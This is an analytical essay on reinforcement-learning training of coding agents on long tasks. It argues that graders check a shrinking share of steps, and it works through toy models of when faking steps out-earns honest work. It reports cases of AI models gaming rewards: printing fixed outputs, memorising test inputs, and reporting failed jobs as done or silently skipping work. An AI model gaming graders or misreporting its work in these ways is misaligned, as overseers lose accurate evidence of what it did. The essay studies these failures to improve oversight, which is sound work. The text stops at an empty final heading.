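# Longer Agentic Training Tasks and Unchecked Intermediate Steps

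## Training on long tasks and the question it raises

In reinforcement learning, a machine-learning model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to improve it at particular kinds of work. Some of that work now involves software tasks in which the model runs commands and edits files for hours before the grader gives a score. One argument in AI safety is that graders check a smaller share of the work as these tasks get longer, so cutting corners gains a growing advantage over doing the task properly.

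The simplest example of the method is a mathematics question with a known answer, such as what remainder 7<sup>100</sup> leaves on division by 13. The model writes out its working and ends with a number. A short script compares that number with the stored answer, 9, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The script doesn't check the working, but there is only one result to get right. Epoch AI noted in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that this kind of automatic checking makes mathematics and programming natural targets for reinforcement learning.

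Many training systems decide which attempts to reinforce by comparing them with one another. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Alibaba built to train its Qwen models on very long tasks. The model makes 16 independent attempts at each task, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group. If four attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the group average is 0.25. The simplest version of the calculation subtracts this average from each reward, so the successes count as +0.75 and the failures as −0.25. Training then makes what the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely and what it wrote in the failed ones less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

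Training on a long coding task follows the same procedure, but the attempt may contain several hundred actions. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how training for a model that reads images and text moved from scoring single responses to scoring multi-step work. For software tasks, the developers compute the reward from test results, checks that older features still work, and a second model's judgement of the submitted code change. All three concern the end product. Rewarding only the final result is called outcome supervision, while process supervision rewards intermediate steps for their own quality.

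### A small database as an example

An agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and edit files, might be asked to build and test a small database. The program must store records on disk, find them by name, delete them on request and lose nothing if the power fails during a write. The agent must also run ten trials in which it kills the program during a write, then write a short report of the results. An honest solution takes about 400 steps. At the end, a script runs 40 tests of storing, finding and deleting records, and the reward is the fraction that pass.

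An episode is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the score. A step is one action within an episode, such as running a command, editing a file or writing down a result. Papers on training often count turns instead. In *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, a turn covers all the tool calls the model commits to at once, so it can contain several steps. Task length is the number of steps an honest solution needs.

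The grader is whatever turns an episode into a reward, whether tests, a script, a written rubric, a judging model or a person. The checked share is the fraction of an episode's steps whose quality the grader examines directly. In the database task, the results of the 40 tests depend on many of the 400 steps, since a program with a broken index will fail some of the tests. But the tests don't cover the ten power-failure trials or the report, so an agent that ran one trial and reported ten would get the same score.

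A shortcut is a way to earn reward without doing part of the work the task's designer intended. For example, an agent might keep every record in memory and write to disk only when the program closes, which works until the power fails. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader or the task instead of doing the task. For example, the agent might overwrite the test script with one that always reports 40 passes. The border between the two is blurred, because a shortcut earns reward only where the grader misses it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces the problem to proxies, such as scoring code by whether it passes the tests when developers want code that works.

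An idealised intended-goal model tries to do what its developers meant, even when something else would score higher, so it runs all ten trials. An idealised reward-seeking model does what it believes the grader will reward, so it runs the trials if it expects the grader to look at them and otherwise has no reason to.

The reward gap is the average reward of a model that takes shortcuts when they raise its reward, minus the average reward of a model that does the task as intended. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first model averages 0.90 on tasks like the database, because it uses the time it saves to get the 40 tests to pass, and the second averages 0.84. The gap is 0.06. It would be zero if the second model had time to spare and passed just as many tests, and negative if the grader caught shortcuts that the first model had predicted would raise its reward.

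### The argument and where it could fail

The argument works only if the share of steps that are checked falls as tasks lengthen, a lower share widens the reward gap, and training turns a wider gap into more shortcut-taking.

If a grader examines the results of 20 steps, it checks half of a 40-step task, a twentieth of a 400-step task, and one step in 200 of a 4,000-step task. The share falls only if the number of checks grows more slowly than the number of steps. A developer can add checks as tasks get longer, for example by writing more tests for a larger program or paying for a second model to read the whole episode.

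Even when a step is unchecked, a shortcut improves the score only if doing the step honestly would lower it, for example by taking time or risking damage to code that already worked. Proper protection against power failure might take the database agent a hundred steps and introduce bugs into reading and writing, which the 40 tests do cover. An agent that skips the protection avoids both problems. But later steps in a long project build on earlier ones, which works against shortcuts. A careless file format at step 30 can make deletion fail at step 300, and the agent then fails a deletion test even though no grader checked the format. Whether the benefits of shortcuts or the delayed penalties grow faster with task length is an empirical question.

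The last link is that if a model cheats successfully during training, training strengthens its tendency to cheat. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, considers this almost a tautology. The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, but its size doesn't follow by definition. Training can't reinforce a shortcut that the model never takes in any of its attempts. Developers also discard some episodes before the model learns from them. The Kwai Keye team, for instance, filters out attempts that its checks verified only weakly.

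If the argument is right, training on longer tasks favours reward-seeking models over intended-goal models, and this would be hard to detect from ordinary scores. The two kinds of model behave alike when the grader checks everything, but differ on work that is hard to check, which includes some of the most important uses of AI. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives the example of AI safety research. An experiment meant to make a model more capable has a fairly clear measure of success, which is whether benchmark performance rises, but a plan for keeping a very capable model safe has no such measure. A model that tries to do well only where it expects a check would therefore speed up capabilities research more than safety research, and could hand over flawed safety work that looks sound.

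The essay covers a wider family of models that it calls fitness-seekers, which includes models that want to be deployed as well as those that want reward. It describes its analysis as speculative. It also considers such models safer in several respects than a model with a hidden long-term plan. A reward-seeking model cares only about the current episode, so its copies have less reason to work together, and its misbehaviour tends to come to light early.

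But poor results on hard-to-check work do not show that a model is reward-seeking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently asked several models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. That result could come from a model that makes an effort only when it expects a check, or from one that tries hard but has had little training on such work, a possibility the Redwood essay itself raises.

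### How long a task models can complete

The best-known public measure of task length, the 50% time horizon, also comes from METR. It is the task length, measured in the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators estimate it by timing skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have the model attempt the same tasks, fit a curve of its success rate against human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%.

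*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models in March 2025, at around 50 minutes. About a year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave roughly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours implies about five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months. These two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the small difference from 3.6 months means little.

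The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. Cotra's 12-hour figure had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, largely because the test contained few very long tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged its set to 228 tasks that January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

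Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in human time. This difference matters for forecasts of ability, but it matters less for the share of work that is checked, which depends on how much work a task contains and not on how hard the work is.

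A more serious limitation is that time horizons measure what finished models can do, while the argument concerns the tasks developers train them on. A model with a 27-hour horizon may have trained mostly on shorter tasks. Human hours are also an imprecise measure of agent steps. METR notes that agents usually finish several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. Still, ability and training length are connected. When a grader gives credit only for complete success, a model learns nothing from a task it fails on every attempt, so longer horizons let developers use longer tasks.

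### How long the training tasks are

Published accounts of training runs give more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of software task. Fixing a single issue in an existing program takes tens of interactions between the model and its environment. Building a whole program from a written specification, as in the database example but usually on a larger scale, takes hundreds and can last for hours. They trained two models on tasks of the second kind. Episodes lasted 1.93 hours on average with the smaller model, a version of Qwen 3.6, and an episode with the much larger Qwen 3.8 came to about 700,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *WAR* (2026), a July 2026 paper on making this kind of training more efficient, gave tens of thousands of tokens as a common context length for software tasks. The two counts may not cover quite the same things,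 but they differ by roughly a factor of ten or more.

The larger Qwen model also ran for longer. For 61% of its tasks, the longest of the 16 attempts took at least four hours, compared with just under 10% for the smaller model. These are clock times, which also depend on how fast the model generates text and how long its tools take to respond, so they don't show how much more work the larger model did. The Qwen team had also raised the time limit for the larger model, and many of the longest attempts ended only because they hit that limit.

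Tests for finished models already go well beyond this. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 software and technical tasks on which attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens, and the longest reached 877 million. This shows what evaluators now ask of agents, but it does not establish that any developer trains on episodes of that size.

In the Qwen runs, a separate model scored each finished program with independently written tests. The system could give credit for partial progress when an attempt ran out of time. Each update to the model used 512 episodes (16 attempts at each of 32 tasks), and each scored episode received a single reward for everything the agent had done in it.

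## What a grader checks when a task takes hours

A grader can base a single score for several hours of work on a lot of evidence or very little. Some graders run the finished program, some read only the agent's final message, and a few get a transcript of every action.

### Tests and scripts

The usual grader for a software task is a set of tests. Visible tests are the ones the agent can read and run while it works, often because they came with the project. They catch features the agent has broken, but an agent can also write code that handles only the inputs in those tests. Developers therefore hide the tests that cover the new work.

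*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes how Surge AI, a training-data company, trained the coding model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of them, the agent had to make a specific change to an existing program. Hidden tests checked the change, and other tests, some from the project's own suite, checked features that had to keep working. If all the existing features still worked, the reward was the fraction of tests for the change that passed. Otherwise it was zero. An agent that passed 3 of 12 tests for a new feature therefore received 0.25, and one that passed all 12 but broke an old feature received nothing. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter main score, which the model receives only if every test of both kinds passes.

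These graders receive the final state of the code, but not the commands the agent ran, the files it read or the approaches it abandoned. Alibaba's Qwen team points out in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that such tests can confirm that a change passes, but not that the agent produced it legitimately. An agent that diagnosed a bug and one that found the published fix online can leave identical files, which earn the same reward.

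The other 700 Surge tasks did not involve changing a program. For these, a hidden script written by an expert inspected the files and settings at the end and scored a list of criteria. Such a script checks only what its author thought of. In *WebHarbor* (2026), a set of copied websites for training agents that use a browser, tasks that only ask the agent to look something up also require it to leave the site unchanged. Without that condition, an agent could cancel somebody's order while finding the right answer and still get full marks.

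### Rubrics and judging models

Tests are a poor way to decide whether a web page looks good or a summary is clear. For such work, developers write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a model judge the work on each one. The Qwen team's rubrics for web pages averaged 26 items, including function, content and appearance. The judge received the source code and screenshots. But a screenshot shows a page in only one state, so a menu that opens only on a click doesn't appear. Models in training also learned to raise their scores by writing longer styling code and scripts. The team then built a judge that assesses how the page behaves in use. One model plans a series of clicks and keystrokes, a program carries them out in a real browser, and the judging model scores the recording along with the code. This covers much more of how the page works, but only the parts that the planned actions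 reach.

For complete programs, the same team used an evaluator agent that turns the specification into a checklist and inspects the code against it. Early versions often read the code without running it, or wrote tests too simple to find real bugs. Some repaired the program before grading it. With better instructions, the evaluator's pick of the best program from a small group matched the original project's tests 67% of the time, up from 58%. The team used this evaluator to select training examples, not as a live reward in reinforcement learning, which would require it to rank all the attempts reliably.

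How much a judge can find depends heavily on the evidence it is given. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 100 episodes in which an agent did personal-assistant work, using 2,586 criteria that people had already marked as met or unmet. Judges were scored by F1, which is high only if a judge catches most of the real failures and raises few false alarms. With the same underlying model, a judge that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65, one that could inspect the files and data at the end scored 0.92, and the paper's own judge, which could also search the transcript, scored 0.96. The judges also differ in design, and a transcript is of little use to a judge that looks in the wrong part of it. Another judge with access to both the transcript and the final files and data scored only 0.52.

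In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to track February spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies that it has done so. The saved report gives $1,147 as the total spent at Amazon, but the account data the agent retrieved during the task gives $1,832.48. The reply contains no sign of the error and the figure in the report is plausible, so a judge can find the mistake only by comparing the report with the transcript.

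Several training systems do grade the course of the episode. KAT-Coder's developers apply automatic penalties throughout for malformed tool calls, garbled text and repetition. They also trained a judging model to read the whole episode and assess whether the agent reproduced the fault, tested its fix and worked sensibly. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it rewards correct and concise code, and adds smaller rewards and penalties for behaviour, such as a penalty for writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. In WebHarbor, the judging model gets the complete list of actions but only three recent screenshots, so it can check that the agent opened a page early on but not what the page showed.

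A grader can process every step and still leave part of the work unchecked, because it may examine only one aspect of each step. A rule against malformed tool calls applies to all 400 steps of the database task, but a correctly formed command can still run the wrong experiment. The Qwen team's monitor checks each command, file access and network request for signs that the agent looked up the solution, but it would not detect skipped power-failure trials.

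### How a step affects the score

A grader checks a step directly when it examines what that step produced. For example, a test can call the delete function that the database agent wrote. When a rubric covers whether the agent tested its fix, the judging model can check by finding the test command in the transcript.

Many other steps show only through their effect on the result, like the careless file format that later makes deletion fail. A mistake in the parser, the code that splits a typed command into its parts, would likewise show up only when queries fail. Mehta and colleagues describe a real task with 20 requirements, one of which was that two functions belong to a particular object. The model wrote both functions but put them elsewhere in the program. It built nearly everything else correctly, but that one decision caused 16 of 137 tests to fail.

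Some problems in an agent's work don't show up in the score. An agent might skip a sanity check on data that happens to be clean, or delete someone else's files to free disk space. It might leave a failed run out of its write-up, or run an experiment with five random seeds (numbers that set the randomness in a run) and report only the best result. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives examples from one researcher's everyday use of Claude models. In one, a script for setting up new machines printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported the job as done. In another, the model skipped substantial parts of a small research project and didn't mention it. Both cases come from ordinary use, not training, but a grader that relied on the model's own account would have missed them.

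Whether a step is detectable depends on the grader as much as on the step. KAT-Coder's developers found that their agents often fixed a bug and then skipped the tests that would show whether the fix had broken anything else. If the fix was sound, the final tests could not reveal that the agent had skipped this check. The developers made testing after a fix one of the things their judging model assesses directly.

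Skipping a sanity check doesn't affect the reward when the code was right anyway, but it lowers the reward when the check would have caught a bug that the hidden tests also catch. Over many attempts, agents that check their own work should therefore score higher. Mehta and colleagues say this is why their trained model began to derive its tests from the specification, whereas the original model had mainly tested cases its code already handled. The explanation is plausible, although they read only pairs of episodes in which the trained model succeeded and the original failed. Checking improves the score only when it protects something the grader measures, so the database agent wouldn't score higher for running the ten power-failure trials, which the 40 tests don't cover.

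### Why a working program is better evidence than a report

A program's parts rely on one another when it runs. To find a record by name, the database has to parse the command, look up the name in its index, go to the right place in the file and read the data in the format an earlier step used to write it. One passing test is therefore evidence about dozens of steps that no grader examined. A mistake in one of those steps goes undetected only if the test doesn't run the faulty code or another mistake cancels it out.

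This evidence shows only that the steps were good enough for the inputs tested, and it applies only to code that the tests run. The Redwood essay describes asking a model to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because nothing they ran had changed.

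It is also hard to tell from a final result which steps were good. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, note that a pass-or-fail reward gives the same zero to an agent that located the bug but didn't finish and one that browsed unrelated files. They also had a judging model score unfinished coding episodes against a rubric. Its scores agreed with the eventual test results in only about 60–65% of comparisons between two attempts, where guessing would give 50%. This is probably partly because good early steps often don't lead to success, and partly because the judge is not good at recognising them.

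With a research report the inference is much weaker, because nothing runs the report. A sentence claiming ten power-failure trials reads the same whether the agent ran ten or one, and a wrong figure in the first table doesn't stop the agent from writing a conclusion. Even a correct conclusion can rest on poor work. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the birthplace of a museum's founder. An agent needs one passage to identify the founder and another to find the birthplace. But it can reach the right city with only one of them, and a grader that compares only the answer would give full credit. The paper's grader gives credit only when the agent also cites all the supporting passages.

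An agent's own checks don't reliably catch its errors. Mehta and colleagues describe a task that required a program to solve equations in two dimensions. The model decided that the problem was really one-dimensional, wrote a solver for that, and tested it on reference data built on the same assumption, so the test could not expose the error. The model still failed the task because an independent grader ran the solver. In a research report, the same test might appear as a successful validation.

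Developers can make reports easier to check by requiring the code and raw data behind every figure. A grader can then rerun the analysis, which would catch an invented number but not a failed run that the agent deleted. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that a reward based on an unfaithful log can give credit for work that never happened, so the record also has to be trustworthy.

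### Counting the checked share

This example compares two versions of the database task, using made-up but reasonable numbers. In the short version, the database can already store and find records, and the agent only has to add deletion. An honest solution takes 40 steps, and the grader runs 10 tests. Ten of the steps edit the delete function that the tests call. Another 20 are work on the index and file format that deletion relies on. The last ten are extra checks that find nothing wrong.

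The long version is the full 400-step task with its 40 tests. Here 40 steps are edits to the functions for storing, finding and deleting that the tests call, and 160 go into the parser, the index, the file format and debugging. The remaining 200 leave no trace in the score: 100 on protection against power failure, 50 on the ten trials, ten on the report and 40 on extra checks that find nothing. (A clumsy attempt at the protection could break something the tests cover, but the tests can't show whether it works.)

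| How the step affects the score | Short task, 10 tests | Long task, 40 tests | Long task, wider grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader checks it directly | 10 (25%) | 40 (10%) | 130 (32.5%) |
| Shows only through the result | 20 (50%) | 160 (40%) | 230 (57.5%) |
| Leaves no trace | 10 (25%) | 200 (50%) | 40 (10%) |

The share of steps that are checked falls from 25% to 10% because the work grew tenfold while the tests grew only fourfold. If we also count steps whose effects are visible in the result, the share falls from 75% to 50%. The bottom row matters most for the argument about shortcuts, because it shows that the number of steps an agent can skip or fake without affecting its score rises from 10 to 200.

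The number of tests can overstate how much of the work is checked, because several tests often check the same piece of it. One misplaced pair of functions, for example, caused 16 tests to fail. The task with 137 tests has nearly one for each of the 150 steps in the original model's median run on DeepSWE, a benchmark of similar feature requests, but those tests may check far fewer steps. For the personal-assistant episodes, we can roughly estimate the share of steps checked. Each episode had about 26 criteria, of which about four concerned how the agent did the work and the rest concerned the outcome. The median episode had 20 tool calls, so if each of those four criteria covered one call, the rubric checked about a fifth of the calls directly.

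### When the share need not fall

The last column of the table shows the long task with a wider grader. A script now kills the program during writes and looks for lost records, and a judging model compares the report with the transcript of the trials. This grader directly checks the 50 steps of trials, the ten steps of report-writing, and 30 edits to the recovery code. The other 70 steps of power-failure work are now reflected in the result. The checked share is 32.5%, higher than for the short task.

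Developers can design tasks so that the number of checks grows with the number of requirements. In the Surge tasks, each stated requirement has at least one check. This is harder to do for whole programs. The Qwen team estimates that fully testing one can easily take hundreds of test cases, too many for people to write at the scale training needs, so it used an evaluator agent that devises its own checks for each program.

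A judge can also do more checking on longer episodes, but this costs more. Running the judge of Sanayei and colleagues on all 100 personal-assistant episodes cost about $298, or $3 per episode. At the same cost per tool call, judging an episode with 400 calls would cost about $60. The Qwen runs described earlier used 512 episodes for each update to the model, so judging them all would cost roughly $30,000 per update. Using a cheaper judging model or checking only a sample of episodes would reduce that cost.

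Reading more doesn't always make a grader more accurate. The Qwen team's evaluator did worse when it read large parts of the code instead of only the parts it needed, and with a longer set of rules it picked the best program 60% of the time instead of 67%. Redwood Research found that AI reviewers sometimes accepted a persuasive write-up of work the agent hadn't done, occasionally even when told to look for that kind of cheating.

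A grader that scores every turn checks more steps as tasks get longer. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) trains a small open model and scores its turns on whether the tool call was accurate and how much useful information it produced. But it uses relatively easy tasks with short episodes, because a model of that size learned more reliably from them, so its results don't show how well such scoring works over hundreds of steps.

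## When the reward for shortcuts grows with length

In the database example, an agent that invents the ten power-failure trials saves time but earns no extra reward, because the 40 tests don't cover them. A shortcut can raise the score directly only if faking the step risks less reward than doing it honestly. Suppose a judging model also read the report and deducted marks for lost records. An honest agent might then have to report a loss, while an agent that made up ten trials with no losses would lose marks only if the judge detected the fabrication.

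### A model with two risks

A small model makes this comparison exact. It is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented.

An episode earns a reward of 1 if nothing goes visibly wrong and 0 otherwise. The grader checks k steps directly, which leaves m steps unchecked. Each honest step has a chance e of failing visibly, meaning that it costs the agent the reward, perhaps by breaking a test much later. Each faked step has a chance q of exposure, which also costs the agent the reward. All these events are independent. The honest agent does every step properly, and the faking agent does only the k checked steps properly. Their chances of earning the reward are:

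- Honest agent: (1 − e)<sup>k+m</sup>
- Faking agent: (1 − e)<sup>k</sup> × (1 − q)<sup>m</sup>

The faking agent's chance divided by the honest agent's is ((1 − q)/(1 − e))<sup>m</sup>. If q is below e, this ratio grows with every unchecked step. If q equals e, it is 1 at every length. If q is above e, it shrinks towards zero, and a reward-seeking model that judged the risks correctly wouldn't fake anything. A step that can't affect the score has an e of zero, so faking it can't be safer than doing it honestly, even if the step is unchecked.

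Research on long tasks often starts from the formula for the honest agent. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents have a roughly constant chance of failing per unit of task length, so doubling the length squares the chance of success. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent with 99% accuracy per step has less than an even chance of getting 69 steps right in a row.

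The table uses an e of 0.01, a q of 0.002 and five checked steps.

| Task length (steps) | Honest agent | Faking agent | Reward gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 4.8 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 24 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | about 3,000 |

The reward gap peaks at 0.51 at about 205 steps, then falls because the faking agent starts to fail most of the time too. The ratio between the two agents' rewards keeps growing, though. At 1,000 steps, 16 faked attempts would include about two successes, while 16 honest ones would almost never include any, so nearly every rewarded attempt would be a fake. The reward alone wouldn't show this. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training with an automatic checker rewards the total share of accepted answers,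 regardless of how many are correct and how many are hacks.

### What determines the two risks

Honest work can fail because the agent makes a mistake or because the grader does. The forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians reviewed. Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions. FrontierMath is not meant for training, but if a developer trained on it, correct reasoning would fail on those problems and only answers matching the faulty key would earn the reward. Moya and colleagues exclude this source of failure from their analysis by assuming that the checker accepts every correct answer.

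Adding a poor detector can make matters worse. For *BenchShield* (2026), researchers gave a language model the task description, transcript and score for 40 episodes and asked whether the agent had hacked the reward. By majority vote over three tries, the model missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest episodes. If flagged agents lost their reward, honest agents would lose it more often than cheating ones, which were flagged only 35% of the time. The sample is small, and the researchers withheld the records that show whether an attempted hack had changed the score. But the result shows why a check has to be judged by how often it would penalize honest agents as well as cheating ones.

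In this model, checking a smaller share of steps matters because it leaves more steps to fake and can lower q. Suppose a grader rereads 20 randomly chosen steps, regardless of task length. As tasks get longer, the number of fakes rises about as fast as the risk per fake falls, so the chance of catching at least one stays roughly the same. Honest work still gets riskier with every step.

The honest failure rate per step, e, may not stay fixed either. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that small gains in accuracy per step greatly extend the length of task a model can finish. Under the simple formula, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the task length at which the model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693. Developers also have a reason to train on tasks that the model passes only some of the time, because a group of attempts that all score the same provides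 no training signal. If they lengthen tasks just fast enough to keep honest success near one half, e falls from 0.01 at 69 steps to 0.001 at 693. With q still at 0.002, faking increases the expected reward below about 350 steps and reduces it beyond that.

Longer tasks can favour faking step by step. This happens if tasks lengthen faster than the model becomes reliable, or if the risk of being caught at each step falls along with the rate of honest failure.

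### One fake for the whole result

An agent may not need to fake each step separately. The database agent could skip the program and write a table of the answers it expects the tests to check for. A 2,900-line "compiler" in *SpecBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks, similarly memorised test inputs. The table is one fake with one risk of exposure, Q, however many steps the honest solution would have taken.

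With a Q of 0.3, the single fake succeeds 70% of the time. Honest work with an e of 0.01 falls below that rate at 36 steps. The gap between their success rates is 0.33 at 100 steps and 0.70 at 1,000, and unlike the gap for step-by-step fakes, it never shrinks as tasks get longer. From 159 steps on, the single fake also succeeds more often than faking each unchecked step at a risk of 0.002.

Even very good detection only postpones the crossing point, which is at ln(1 − Q)/ln(1 − e) steps. If the grader catches nine fakes out of ten, faking becomes the better strategy at 230 steps. This is because a caught fake scores zero, the same as an honest failure, so an agent that would probably have failed anyway loses little by faking unless caught fakes carry a penalty.

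The calculation also assumes that Q stays the same as tasks grow. A larger program usually has more features and more varied tests, so it is harder to fake all at once. If each additional step adds a chance of exposure, the single fake behaves like the step-by-step ones, and the outcome again depends on whether that chance is higher or lower than e.

### Partial credit

Much of the gap comes from the all-or-nothing reward. If each step instead earned its own share of the reward, the honest agent would average 0.99 at any length. The faking agent would average 0.998 on its unchecked steps, so the gap would be 0.0076 at 100 steps and could never exceed 0.008. Most partial-credit graders fall between these two cases, because one early mistake can fail many tests.

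Even a gap this small can matter, because some common algorithms divide each reward by the spread within the group of attempts. The honest agent's score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.010 at 100 steps and 0.003 at 1,000. Relative to this variation, the gap grows from less than one standard deviation at 100 steps to about two and a half at 1,000.

Partial credit can also create new shortcuts if it rewards signs of progress that are easy to produce. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a reward that adds 0.1 for each expected message in a program's output, such as confirmation that the data has loaded. A program that printed this message without loading anything would earn the same 0.1. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a program that runs and prints anything scores 0.6 even if it passes no tests.

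*Agnostics* (2025), a system for training models in less common programming languages, provides direct evidence that models exploit such rewards. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to write Lua, giving a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without error but printed the wrong answer and 1 to programs that passed every test. In two runs, the models solved 13.3% and 15.6% of held-out problems, compared with 24.8% for a model trained without partial credit. The models trained with partial credit often called their answer a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed output, such as "0".

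On a second benchmark, they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, against 23.0% for the same comparison model. That difference may be noise, since two other runs with the ordinary reward scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The drop on the held-out problems and the content of the programs are stronger evidence.

The rewards explain why the model prints "0". Doing so is almost certain to earn 0.2, while an honest attempt earns 1 if it is right, 0.2 if it runs but is wrong, and nothing if it crashes. Printing "0" therefore earns more on average whenever the chance of solving the problem is less than a quarter of the chance of crashing. If the model never solves a problem, any risk of crashing makes printing "0" the better option. These problems were short, but the model would face the same incentive more often on longer tasks that it rarely completes.

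### Correcting errors along the way

Honest agents can lower e by repairing their mistakes before the grader sees the result. An agent that repaired half its mistakes in the 100-step example would succeed 61% of the time instead of 37%. If it repaired 80% of them, e would fall to 0.002, the same as q, and faking would have no advantage at any length.

Wang, Wen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model in which an error contaminates the work and may later make it unrecoverable. Raising the chance of recovery at each step from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance of avoiding irreversible failure over 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. But an agent can also improve its fakes, for instance by running them against the visible tests. Better checking helps honest work relative to faking only if it lowers e by more than it lowers q.

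It is less clear how often agents recover in practice. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, the study doesn't measure how often agents catch their mistakes and go on to succeed.

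### Failure rates that vary

The formula also assumes that every honest step is equally risky. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord withdrew his earlier suggestion of a constant failure rate after Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data found that agents' failure rates fall as a task proceeds. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also suggests a falling rate. It found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed half the time. A constant failure rate would make it only about three times shorter.

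The difference is large for long tasks. With a constant failure rate and a 50% chance of success at 69 steps, an honest agent would complete a 690-step task about 0.1% of the time. With the declining rate that Ord describes, it would succeed about 6% of the time. The faking agent in the example would succeed 24% of the time at that length, so it would be about four times as likely to succeed as the honest agent, rather than about 250 times. Ord's curve also makes honest work less reliable on short tasks, so shortcuts there are more attractive than the constant-rate formula predicts.

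But a falling average rate doesn't show that any single task gets safer as the agent works through it. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same success curve. Agents tend to fail early on the hard tasks, so the attempts still going after many steps are mostly on easy ones. This matters because a reward-seeking model decides whether to fake task by task, and it may have a strong reason to fake a hard task but none to fake an easy one of the same length.

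Zhao also tested whether steps get harder when they belong to a longer task. A small Qwen model worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. The average failure rate per step therefore rose from about 0.6% to 1.4%. A second model showed a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps.

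Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and the models answered in a single turn without tools, so the result may not apply to coding agents. If it does, longer tasks raise e even on steps whose content hasn't changed, and shortcuts increase reward by more than the simple formula predicts.

Failures can also cluster within a task. *LEAD* (2026) found that on long puzzles, models' errors concentrated on a few hard steps. In the 100-step example, suppose that ten of the 95 unchecked steps each fail 8% of the time and the other 85 each fail 0.14% of the time. An honest agent still succeeds 37% of the time. An agent that fakes only the ten hard steps succeeds 83% of the time, compared with 79% if it fakes all 95, because the easy steps are safer to do than to fake. The advantage of faking therefore depends mostly on how many hard steps a longer task adds. A grader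 that checked those ten steps would remove almost all of the advantage, even with most of the work left unchecked.

### Limited budgets

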